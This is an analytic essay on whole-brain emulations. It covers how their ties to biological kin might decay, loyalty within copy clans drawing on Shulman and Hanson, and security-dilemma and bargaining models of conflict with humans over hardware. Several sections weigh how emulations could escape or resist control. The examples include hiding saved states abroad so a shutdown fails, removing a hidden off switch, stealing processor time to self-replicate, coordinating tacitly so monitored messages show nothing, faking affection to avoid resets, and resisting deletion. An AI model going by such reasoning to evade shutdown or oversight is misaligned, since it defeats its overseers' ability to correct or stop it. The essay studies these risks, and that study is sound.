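The best evidence on how closeness changes after people move on to a new stage of life is a small study, *Managing Relationship Decay* (Roberts and Dunbar, 2015), which followed 25 English school leavers for 18 months. They rated their closeness to a total of 1,291 relatives and friends from 1 to 10. Closeness to old friends fell by about 0.8 points in the first eight months and by another 0.3 in the next nine. Closeness to relatives rose by 0.6 points and then stayed about the same. Of the friends in a student's inner circle at the start, 49 per cent were still there at the end, compared with 70 per cent of the relatives.

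Students who went to university drifted away from their old friends whether or not they moved to another city. Those who made the most new friends later lost the most closeness to old friends and relatives. Long-standing friendships faded as fast as recent ones. *The costs of family and friends* (2011), which also followed 25 students through this change, found that friendships suffered more than family ties when people were in touch less often.

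An emulation would be like a student who goes to university and never comes home for the holidays. It would make new friends among other emulations, and its old friendships would probably end first. Its ties to close family might last longer, even if visits took great effort. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people travelled further to see parents, children and siblings than more distant relatives, even after the researchers accounted for emotional closeness. People made long trips to see distant relatives only if they felt close to them.

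The faster an emulation ran, the more subjective time it would have before the biological people it knew died. People who live abroad for 40 years usually lose their parents in that time, but an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 40 years in about two weeks, and almost everyone it knew would still be alive. A mother with 20 years left to live would be alive for another 20,000 subjective years and would outlast most of the emulation's acquaintances. This speed would be hard for parents of young children, who would wait 12,000 subjective years for a six-year-old daughter to turn 18. An emulation running at human speed would watch her grow up normally, but after a century it would have outlived nearly everyone who knew its original.

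### A thousand years away from home

Only studies of migrants cover decades. Waldinger (2007), in *Between Here and There*, analysed a 2006 survey of 1,429 Latino immigrants in the United States:

| | Under 10 years in the US | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Send remittances | 63% | 36% |
| Phone someone at home at least weekly | 62% | 19% |
| Call their country of birth their "real homeland" | 69% | 32% |

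The remittance figures can give a rough rate of decay. Suppose that the two groups had been away for 5 and 35 years on average, which is a guess. If the share who send money halves at regular intervals, the curve that fits both figures is

share sending money = 69% × 2^(−*t*/37)

where *t* is the number of years away, so the share halves every 37 years. A hyperbola, the same shape as in the studies of social discounting, fits the two figures equally well:

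share sending money = 72% / (1 + *t*/35)

For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, the two curves imply the following:

| Calendar time | Subjective years | Regular halving | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 30 | 39% | 39% |
| 1 month | 82 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 months | 250 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 0.0000005% | 2.4% |

The two curves are almost the same within the range of the data, but in a population of a billion emulations, about five would still be sending money after one calendar year under the first curve, and 24 million under the second. Regular halving is probably too pessimistic, because people with weak ties give up early, and those with stronger ties give up more slowly. But no one has ever been away from home for 250 years, so the true curve could also be worse than either of these.

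The figures also have problems. Waldinger compares different people who arrived at different times, rather than following the same people over time. Cubans, who faced legal limits on contact with Cuba, make up an unusually large share of those away longest. Some long-settled migrants have no close relatives left to support. Among Asian Americans, 38 per cent of those with immediate family in the ancestral country sent money, compared with 13 per cent of those without. Fast emulations would keep their living relatives for far more subjective years, so the part of the decline that comes from losing relatives might not apply to them.

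Closer studies disagree about whether remittances decline over time. Piotrowski and Strzelecki, in *Remittance Decay among Polish Emigrants in the UK, Germany, Netherlands and Ireland*, separated the effect of time abroad from the effects of when people left and when they were surveyed. They found a decline in Germany and the United Kingdom, mixed results in Ireland and no decline in the Netherlands. Elsewhere, remittances often rise before they fall. *The time pattern of remittances and the decay hypothesis* found that they peak after about eight years among migrants in South Africa, and Gounder (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Time Pattern of Remittances*, found a peak after about 17 years among Tongans in New Zealand. Czaika and Spray, in *Drivers and dynamics of internal and international remittances*, found that payments within Indian families rise and fall twice. Brown, in *Do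 migrants' remittances decline over time?*, found no decline among Tongans and Western Samoans in Sydney, who sent money partly to invest at home. Because migrants also send money for their own benefit, remittances are an imperfect measure of affection.

Emulations would also have much less contact than migrants do. If an emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, a weekly phone call from a biological parent would come once every 19 subjective years. Migrants who spoke to their mothers that rarely might forget them much faster than Waldinger's figures suggest.

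Employers could also change the share of attached emulations by choosing whom to copy. An employer who found that emulations with children at home were distracted could copy childless ones instead. Another might prefer parents because they might work hard to support their families, as many migrants do.

### Going back to an early saved state

Perhaps few emulations would ever spend 1,000 subjective years away from home. Hanson told MIT IDE that most emulations would be near the middle age at which people are most productive. Suppose an employer scans someone at 35, finds that her emulation does its best work at a subjective age of 55, and saves its state at that age. Every copy started from that state will be 20 subjective years from home, whatever the calendar date. On either of the curves above, nearly half of such copies would still send money to relatives.

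Employers would have trouble using the same saved state for long, however. An emulation saved in January and restarted in March would have missed about 160 subjective years of changes in technology, law and slang. For most jobs, it would be cheaper to copy an emulation that had lived through those changes, but the copy would inherit its weaker memories of home along with its skills.

Clans could keep early states for particular purposes. For example, a clan might let copies from the day after the scan decide any question that affected biological humans. These copies would still feel the affection and any grudges the person had when scanned, so a man scanned during a quarrel with his brother would still be angry with him centuries later. They would also know very little about the world they were deciding for.

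The main difficulty with restarting emulations from saved states is that older emulations would have to agree to it, and those who had stopped caring about biological humans would have the least reason to give power to copies who still cared. Biological humans could insist on restarts if they controlled the saved states, but this would be close to the resetting that Salamon associated with "Big Brother". An emulation that knew its owners would replace it as soon as its affection faded might exaggerate its affection.

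### How many people these ties would cover

Even if attachment never faded, it would cover few people. Take 300 originals, in line with Hanson's estimate, and suppose each of them knows 150 people well, a common estimate of how many relationships one person can keep up. Together they know at most

300 × 150 = 45,000 people

out of some eight billion, or about one person in 178,000. The real number would be lower, because successful people often know one another. The school leavers in Roberts and Dunbar's study listed only 52 relatives and friends on average, which would bring the total down to 15,600.

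Counting friends of friends adds at most 6.75 million people, less than 0.1 per cent of humanity, if each of the 45,000 knows another 150. Even if no two originals had a friend in common, there would have to be more than 53 million of them for every biological human to know one. A society that wanted these ties to protect people would therefore need to scan very widely and stop employers from copying only a few hundred of the people scanned.

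These 45,000 people would be extremely well connected. The mother of a widely copied engineer might have hundreds of millions of devoted children, some of them rich. But they could look after her without helping her neighbours, by paying her bills or moving her somewhere safe. They might oppose a law to seize all biological humans' property but accept one that exempted her.

### From ancestors to humanity

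Emulations who care about their biological families might come to care about biological humans in general, as some migrants support their home countries as well as their relatives there. In Im and Budiman's survey, 20 per cent of Asian Americans had given money or time to a charity in their ancestral country in the past year, not far below the 27 per cent who had sent money to someone there. The share who had given to a charity there was 23 per cent among immigrants and 11 per cent among those born in the United States. People who considered religion very important were more likely to give, and Hanson expects emulations to be unusually religious. But 64 per cent had given to an American charity, so most people's giving had moved to the country where they lived.

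A sense of common fate can last even longer than giving. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 4,923 Hispanic adults, most of those born in the United States said that what happens to other Hispanics in the country affects their own lives. Emulations would be more directly connected to biological humans than migrants' grandchildren are to the old country, because they would remember being biological humans. They might think of all biological humans as "where we come from" long after they had stopped writing to any of them.

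The psychology of kinship gives this hope little support. People become attached to siblings by growing up with them, a process that can't attach anyone to humanity as a whole. Hamilton's rule doesn't predict altruism toward all humans either, because biologists measure relatedness against the population average, which makes it about zero between typical strangers. An emulation could also honour its ancestors without helping anyone alive. Its original would be dead, since present scanning methods destroy the brain, and the emulation might feel that it had done its duty by remembering the original and the original's parents.

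However, biological humans might not need much care. Supporting an elderly relative can take years of work and much of a family's income, but biological humans who own capital would mainly need emulations not to take it. Even faint gratitude to ancestors might be enough for that, as long as the property wasn't worth too much to the emulations.

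## Loyalty among copies of the same person

An emulation that had lost touch with its biological family would still have its clan, the other copies of the same person, and most of them would run at about its own speed. Emulations should identify more with their clans than with emulations as a whole, because clan members differ less from one another relative to how much they differ from outsiders (a higher meta-contrast ratio). Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust families or identical twins. One very united clan might therefore be more dangerous to biological humans than emulations in general.

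### Shulman's argument

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members not only trust each other but would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The argument starts from the claim that owners could profit by deleting workers. Kaufman describes repeatedly reusing an emulation saved at its peak. An owner who did this could delete each copy after a short task and run a fresh one on the same hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour, because ordinary workers get tired, bored and distracted and have to sleep.

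Skipping sleep and leisure would be a big advantage by itself. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and an ordinary emulation runs all day but works only 12 hours. It has to earn $2 for each hour of work to cover its hardware, while a copy that runs only when it works has to earn $1. If the copy's clan charges $1.50 an hour, an ordinary emulation that matches that price can't pay for its hardware.

Shulman expects training to matter even more. A clan could teach a million copies by different methods, make the next generation by copying the best pupils, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, although most such changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Emulations who minded deletion would try to escape, so clans whose members accepted deletion would improve faster.

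The same methods would give many workers identical loyalties. A clan could test one saved state exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and then replace each copy started from it before the copy's values drifted. Members could then trust one another without courts or police. For example, they could keep a valuable training method secret even though any of them might get rich by selling it.

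With wages close to the cost of upkeep, even a modest advantage would let such clans outbid everyone else for hardware. A government could ban the practice, but a country that allowed it might soon be rich enough to overpower its neighbours. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would probably predominate unless some global authority prevented it.

### Would copies accept deletion?

Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a conversation or carrying out an earlier plan. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing about being five, but she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on back to five. On this view, a copy made last night preserves nearly everything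 that matters about an emulation deleted today. Shulman compares the deletion to waking up with no memory of a night's drinking.

A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Deleting a copy is different, because no one will remember the copy's last hour, whereas the person who steps out of the machine remembers stepping in. Shulman acknowledges that the question covers only future "descendants" and not "copy-siblings". The loss also grows with time, so an emulation that might not mind losing an hour of work might fight to keep ten years of memories and a marriage.

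Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, calls copies' resistance to deletion a "huge potential source of conflict". The reviewer adds that copies given only enough computing time for their tasks would have little chance to work out how to escape.

Shulman's argument doesn't require most people to accept deletion, because employers could copy the few who do. He also shows how loyalty between copies could grow out of selfishness. Suppose an emulation that cares only about its own future selves is about to split in two. It cares equally about both future copies, so it has a reason to make them care about each other, and it could train itself to have that concern before the split.

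But an emulation can accept deletion without being loyal. If it thinks of deletion as forgetting, it gives up very little by agreeing to it, and could be selfish about everything else. Its copies might quarrel as soon as they had separate bank accounts. Shulman's other example is a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life's projects. She is loyal, but to her country, which may be full of biological humans.

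### A war that kills nine in ten

To show how superorganisms would behave in a conflict, Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

If the inhabitants care mainly about their own survival, each sees attacking as a 90 per cent chance of death. If death counts as zero, victory would have to make a survivor's life more than ten times as good as in peacetime to justify the risk. Hardly anything could do that, so they don't attack.

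A superorganism's members care about what the group can do after a conflict. If a group of a million loses 90 per cent of its members, any of the 100,000 survivors can be the template for new copies. To return to a million, the group must expand its hardware tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If hardware doubles every three weeks, the group recovers in about ten weeks, or sooner if it captures the loser's resources. Shulman says that losing 90 per cent would be no worse for such a group than everyday deletion and replacement.

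Biological humans would fear death in a conflict with a superorganism, whose members would not. The humans could threaten to bomb data centres if emulations attacked them, but killing most of the superorganism's members wouldn't deter it. They would have to threaten something it valued, such as its last saved states. If such a clan could double its resources by winning and cares only about its expected resources, it will attack unless the chance of losing everything is at least one half. A clan with saved states in several secret places could make that chance very small.

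The example is extreme, since first strikes seldom work perfectly. Human governments don't always behave like the cautious power either, because leaders have often sent other people to die in wars they started. A superorganism might not want a war at all. If its members all aimed to protect biological humans, they would count those humans' deaths as a loss even if they didn't count their own.

### Hanson's reply

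Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an October 2011 post on his blog. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values or that such values are easy to maintain.

Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of what Shulman wants. Farmers long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and more efficient farmers often displaced them. An emulation could agree, before anyone started it, to begin with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Clans would need people who accepted such deals peacefully, but he thinks this would take much less selection than producing people devoted to a superorganism. Clans would also need property law to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and they could then apply it among their own members with little extra effort.

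Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind, though Hanson reads Shulman as treating them as a small file that a clan could easily store in every mind. A copy that spent years running a prison might come to want different things from a copy that spent them nursing, and finding and removing such differences could take a lot of work. Restarting everyone from one saved state would prevent the drift, but it would also erase what each copy had learned. Even the copy that was best on average might be worse at each job than a copy that specialized in it. Hanson adds that evolution has already made people good at loyalty within teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

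Finally, he argues that values match better at smaller scales, within one brain more than within a family or species, and within a firm more than within a nation. Easier value sharing might make loyal groups somewhat larger, but he sees no reason to expect them to include a whole civilization. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he says that industrial economies had to suppress strong family clans, whose nepotism kept people from moving to new jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. He expects emulated firms and cities to be wary of copy clans for the same reason.

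Hanson is probably right about most ordinary work, since an accountant can keep the books without sharing her employer's deepest values. He is less convincing about work that courts can't supervise. Nobody can sue an army after a successful mutiny. Hanson quotes Shulman's war example but doesn't explain how contracts would restrain either side.

The cost of testing for loyalty would also depend on the job. Suppose testing one saved state takes ten million hours of work. If copies of that state then work a billion hours as guards, testing adds 1 per cent to the total hours. If they work only 10,000 hours as specialists in an obscure branch of law, testing takes a thousand times as many hours as the job itself. Soldiers, guards and police would therefore be among the cheapest workers to make uniformly loyal, and biological humans would have most reason to fear them. Hanson concedes in a note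 added to his post that workers copied from the same trained emulation would find it a bit easier to coordinate.

His objection about specialists would be weaker if copies could pool what they had learned. Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest in *Coalescing Minds* that software connections between emulated brains might let minds share memories or merge into one. They argue that merging could also assure each mind that the other was fully committed to a common goal. This is very speculative, and in Hanson's scenario nobody understands brains well enough to do it.

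### Identical twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that psychologists can study. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Typically, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, but a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 and the partner gets none. Someone who cares only about their own points will always cheat. Someone who gives the partner's points a weight *w* of at least two thirds will always cooperate. Cheating gains the most against a cooperative partner, and even then cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to them, which is at least the 5 they would get by cheating.

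Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs play a prisoner's dilemma game in *Cooperation and competition between twins*. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously. Identical twins also seem to be better at coordinating without talking. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, identical twins aged 7 to 13 gave matching answers more often than fraternal twins or unrelated siblings of the same age. If emulated copies were even better at this, a government that read all of a clan's messages might see no sign of a revolt. But the government could start another copy from the same saved state and see what that copy did.

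Two Spanish teams have surveyed twins about sacrifice. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, asked 1,443 twins whether they would give their lives to save their twin. Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, asked three groups totalling 898 twins about identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group or another person, and about some of its possible effects. These are the average answers on scales from 0 to 10:

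| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Would give my life to save my twin | 7.91 | 7.44 (same sex) |
| Feel fused with my twin | 7.81 | 6.86 (same sex) |
| Would trust my twin again after a disappointment | 9.59 | 8.63 |
| Would do more for my twin than for my parents | 6.00 | 5.01 |
| Would do more for my twin than for my children | 3.86 | 2.97 |

The differences consistently favour identical twins but are modest. Women's willingness to die for a twin was about one point higher than men's, more than twice the gap between identical and fraternal twins. Being identical made no significant difference to whether people would fight for their twin. All the answers were about hypothetical choices.

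Even identical twins mostly put their own children ahead of each other. Copies made after the birth of a child would all remember that child as their own, so this conflict might not arise between them. They might instead compete to be the child's parent.

Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, found something similar among 55 pairs of twins in Singapore, aged seven to nine, who played a game with marbles. Fraternal pairs competed more when the twins had to take turns to win, but identical pairs competed much more when every success rewarded both twins. The identical twins fought over which end of the apparatus to use. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin is clearly in charge. Copies would be even more evenly matched, and they would start with the same claims. For example, two copies of a married woman could divide her savings, but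 both would have a claim to her marriage because both would remember marrying her husband.

### Battalions and work teams

People can also feel fused with others who are not family. In an earlier study, Vázquez's co-authors William Swann and Harvey Whitehouse found that Libyans who felt more fused with their battalions were more likely to fight on the front line in the 2011 revolution. Some of that fusion may have come from the fighting, since other research links fusion to shared suffering.

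Vázquez and colleagues suggest that looking alike and sharing experiences both encourage fusion. Copies would look more alike and share more experiences than any twins, at least at first. However, a battalion contains many different people, so an emulation might bond at least as strongly with colleagues from other clans. Hanson expects many emulations to belong to teams whose members start work together, end or retire together and mostly socialize with one another. Loyalty to such a team could pull members away from their clans.

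### Loyal police and human allies

Biological humans could use saved states too. Shulman recommends using selection, testing and cultivation to make the first emulations benevolent. A government might find an emulated officer who would refuse any order to harm civilians, and staff its police force with short-lived copies of her. Because each new copy would start from the same saved state, the force's loyalty to biological humans would be as stable as another clan's hostility. Shulman warns that copies with fixed values could enforce a permanent totalitarian state as well as a liberal democratic constitution.

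Any mistake in choosing the officer would affect the whole force. Suppose one officer in a hundred would join a coup. In a force of a million different people, 10,000 would join and the other 990,000 could stop them. In a force copied from one officer, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody would join and a 1 per cent chance that everybody would. Drawing equally on five clans would reduce the chance of a disloyal majority to about one in 100,000, but only if the clans' loyalties were independent. They might not be if all five had passed the same flawed test.

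Shulman suggests a similar check for treaties between superorganisms that distrust each other. Each superorganism would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any team member could alert the outside world to a violation. The teams would be regularly reset to saved states so they couldn't carry secrets home. Biological humans might take part through emulations they had tested themselves.

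Rivalry between clans might also make biological humans useful as allies. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of emulated cities. Suppose two clans have 48 and 47 per cent of the votes in such a city, and biological humans have the other 5. Either clan could win with the humans' support, and the humans might ask for much less in return than the rival clan would. The humans would lose this advantage if one clan grew to 51 per cent, or if the two clans agreed to divide the humans' property.

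## Control of computing hardware and the security dilemma

Whatever clans and alliances emulations formed, all of them would need computers and electricity to keep running. For biological humans, controlling the hardware would be the surest way to stop emulations that attacked them. Each side could therefore want control of the same data centers for purely defensive reasons, since emulations could hardly feel safe while humans were able to switch them off, and humans might feel unsafe without that ability.

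### Precautions that look like threats

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. What one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe, so both arm even though neither wants war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could protect its shipping, but any such fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Germany had to plan for that possibility whatever Britain intended.

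Most precautions that emulations and biological humans could take would have the same drawback:

| Precaution | Defensive purpose | Threat to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fit data centres with an off switch | Stopping an attack | One order could stop every emulation in the building |
| Emulations hide saved states abroad | Surviving a shutdown | Emulations have less to lose from starting a war |
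| Emulations buy their own power stations | Running through a blackout | Humans lose a peaceful means of pressure |
| Humans inspect the computers | Finding plans for an attack | Inspectors learn where to strike |

According to Jervis, the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both sides can be safe with forces of about the same size when defence is easier, but when attack is easier, even a peaceful state may strike first because waiting to be attacked is worse.

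Attack would probably be easier than defence at first. Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, and a city that depended on one or two power lines would be almost as fragile as a person. States are usually much harder to destroy, which gives them time to see what a neighbour intends. The speed of emulations would make the dilemma worse. If soldiers drove for an hour to reach a data centre, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that hour as about six weeks in which to prepare, provided they noticed. Humans who wanted to be able to shut emulations down would therefore want a switch that worked instantly and without warning, which is the kind that emulations would fear most.

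It would also be hard to tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. A fortress looks different from a tank, but the same rack of computers could run a thousand emulated nurses or hackers.

Beliefs about these things also matter. In 1914 most European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, but machine guns and trenches proved them wrong. Jervis thinks that if they had known, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead. Rosato (2026) doubts that such differences matter much, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If the same were true of emulations and humans, stronger walls around data centres wouldn't end their rivalry. But great powers have no government above them, whereas emulations and biological humans might share one.

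### Groups that nobody protects

In the early 1990s, many ethnic groups in Yugoslavia and the former Soviet Union lost the governments that had kept order between them. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, argues that such groups face the same security dilemma as states, often in a worse form. Emulations might be in a similar position even under a working government. If the police took ten minutes to reach a data centre, emulations running at the usual speed-up would experience the wait as a week.

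New groups tend to have simple armies, mostly infantry, so their strength depends on how many people will fight and how united they are. Each group therefore sees the others' unity as a military threat. When leaders unite their people in self-defence, often through one-sided histories of past wrongs, neighbouring groups become afraid and do the same. A clan of a million copies that trusted one another completely could alarm biological humans even if it only wanted to be left alone.

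When members of a group live in scattered places, attacking can look like the only way to protect them. Many Serbs in Croatia lived in such areas, which Posen calls islands, and Serbia could rescue them only by invading. Serbia also had a reason to act soon, because in 1991 it was much better armed than Croatia but could not expect that advantage to last. Emulations in data centres in countries run by biological humans would be similarly isolated. If those countries began to mistreat them, free emulations elsewhere might think that only a quick attack could save them.

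Weapons stores were another danger. Yugoslavia had trained most of its men as soldiers, so anyone who captured a depot would probably know how to use the weapons in it. In October 1990 the Yugoslav army began to impound the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence force, and the Croats sped up their own preparations. Computers would be even more valuable to capture than guns, since whoever took them could immediately run copies on them. A government that impounded emulations' spare hardware during a crisis might provoke the attack it feared.

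Two cases can't establish a general theory, and Yugoslavia's leaders did much to stir up fear for their own purposes. Posen was more hopeful about Russia and Ukraine, partly because both had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, but he warned that giving them up could be dangerous for Ukraine. Ukraine had handed them over by 1996, in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It's unclear whether Ukraine could have used the weapons, since Moscow controlled the launch codes, and fear alone doesn't explain an attack by the much stronger side. Still, emulations whose originals remembered Ukraine would be reluctant to trade their hidden saved states for a promise of good treatment.

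### Why two sides might fight instead of bargaining

Fear doesn't fully explain war, because frightened people can still make a deal. War destroys things that both sides want, so some agreement should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995) shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* when such agreements exist and why rational leaders may fail to reach them.

Suppose that A and B have to divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A can then expect *p* − *a* from war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both sides prefer peace if

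*p* − *a* < A's share < *p* + *b*

Suppose emulations would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war with biological humans over the world's computing hardware, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the hardware's value by fighting, whoever won. Both sides would then do better under any split that gave emulations between 20 and 40 per cent of the hardware than by going to war. The width of this range equals the two losses added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide the hardware finely enough to reach such a split.

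One reason they might still fight is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russia thought. Russia would not have believed a mere claim, and proof would have revealed Japan's plan of attack, so Russia refused to compromise. Emulations with backups in twenty secret places would have the same trouble convincing humans that a shutdown would fail, because the most convincing proof would be to reveal where the backups are. Humans with a hidden off switch could deter emulations by telling them about it, but the emulations would then try to remove it.

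An advantage to striking first could also leave no peaceful split that both sides would keep to. Suppose that emulations would win with probability 0.7 if they attacked first, but only 0.3 if humans did. If war also caused each side losses worth 0.1 of the stake, each would need at least 0.6 of it to hold back, which adds up to more than the whole. Both would still be better off with an even split than with a war in which they attacked simultaneously, but each would be tempted to break it by attacking first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been this large in practice, and thinks it more often makes wars with other causes harder to avoid.

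### A first strike by biological humans

The most worrying version of the problem for emulations is a shift in power. A side that is growing stronger has a commitment problem. It might sincerely promise to ask for little later, but the other side has no way to hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

Suppose there are two periods, with a stake of 1 in each. A war in the first period decides who gets both stakes. Emulations would win a war now with probability 0.3, but in the second period, when they have more hardware and more copies, they would win with probability 0.9. War costs each side 0.1. If biological humans fight at once, they can expect

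2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

If they wait, the best they can hope for in the first period is the whole stake, worth 1. In the second period, emulations could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and would accept no less, which leaves at most 0.2 for the humans:

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

So the humans attack first, even though the emulations have not harmed them and have offered them everything in the first period. If the emulations bargained as hard as they could in the second period, the humans would get nothing then, and waiting would be worth only 1 to them.

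Both sides would be better off than in a war if humans got the whole first stake and 0.4 of the second. Humans would then have 1.4 and the emulations 0.6, while the emulations could expect only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting now. But humans can foresee that once the second period came, the emulations could get 0.8 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 0.6.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not fear a future attack. No one has to be mistaken or unusually greedy either. Biological humans could understand emulations perfectly, and even like them, and still strike.

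These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. With the same costs and starting point, humans would attack if they expected the emulations' chance of winning to rise above 0.8, and would have no reason to attack if they expected it to stay at or below 0.6. Between those values, the decision would depend on how much they expected emulations to demand in bargaining. Real governments are also less decisive than this example assumes. In 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders readier to risk a war, but Fearon doubts it would have caused one without other disputes.

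The same reasoning applies between human governments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that bluffing and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any one country builds superintelligence. A country whose rival was about to start running a billion emulated engineers would have a similar reason to bomb the rival's data centres, and the emulations inside might die in a conflict between biological humans.

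### Stealing processor time

Emulations might gain strength very fast by breaking into other people's computers, whereas most countries gain it slowly by building factories and training soldiers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger of emulation is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can in practice enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilize relations between human powers if processor time is easy to steal.

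An honest emulation that wanted a million copies of itself would have to pay for a million computers, and their owners would know about it, but one that stole computers would need neither money nor permission. If each copy took one calendar day to break into another machine and start a new copy there, one copy would become more than a million in 20 days. At 1,000 times human speed, each copy would have 2.7 subjective years to plan each break-in. Some of the stolen machines might already be running other emulations, who could die.

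Easy theft would cause both of the problems Fearon describes. No government could tell how many of its computers a rival could take over, and the rival would keep quiet about the flaws so that nobody fixed them. The balance of power could also change within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate and a strong temptation to attack at the first sign of trouble. When theft is hard, emulations have to buy their hardware, so other people can watch their strength grow and have time to respond.

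Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. If each emulation needed a whole supercomputer and ran slower than a biological human, governments could learn how to treat the first dozen before there were millions. If hardware were already cheap and fast, there might be millions almost at once.

Sandberg has modelled when emulation might arrive, assuming that it requires enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, notes that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature affects how much warning people will get. Emulations should start out slow and expensive if hardware is the last obstacle, whereas if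 scanning is last, the computers needed to run them will already exist.

The second order now seems more likely, because simulations have grown much larger than brain maps. Hardware could still be the obstacle, since a faithful copy might need far more computing power than today's simulations. But if human emulation is decades away, each new generation of processors makes the gradual start that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for in 2014 less likely.

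They suggest, less confidently, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Many people's scans would presumably be ready by the time anyone could run them, and a single clan would find it harder to dominate a large and varied first population.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about secrecy also depends on computer security. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, openly published methods and software would make the technology safer. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole enough processor time could also run emulations. They lean towards thinking that computers can be secure, and tentatively recommend open research.

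Emulations might never become powerful enough for the security dilemma to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo, argues that they will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. In that case they might own little hardware, and biological humans would have less reason to fear them. But emulations would have to outbid more productive software for the computers they ran on, and both groups would depend on whoever controlled the purpose-built AI.

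### Attack and defence in software

Attackers have long had an advantage in computer security because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. Machine-checked proofs could reduce this advantage. Such a proof shows, in steps that a program can verify, that software will never fail in some specified way. In 2009 Australian researchers completed one for seL4, a small kernel (the core program that decides what other programs may do). AI systems now find flaws in widely used software and also write machine-checked proofs.

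This probably helps attackers more at first, since most software in use has never been formally verified. In the long run it may help defenders more, because attackers can use a flaw only until the owners repair it, while a proof rules out a whole class of flaws for as long as the software stays the same.

Fast emulations would have much more time to exploit any flaw that remained. If owners took a week to install a repair, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have 19 subjective years to use the flaw. But biological humans could use other AI to find and repair flaws faster than they could themselves.

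Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the machine it runs on. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets. And a proof can't stop a guard from selling a password or a soldier from cutting a cable. If software became very hard to attack, physical possession of computers would matter more. Emulations would then be safer from theft of their processor time but just as exposed to whoever controlled the power supply, so good security could leave the conflict over who can shut them off unresolved.

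### Sharing the switch

Control of the off switch seems indivisible, since humans either can turn a data centre off or they can't. Fearon lists indivisible stakes as a third possible cause of war but doubts that they matter much, since people can take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Two equally strong sides could toss a coin for the switch, and both would prefer that to a war. But the loser might fight anyway, having nothing left to protect.

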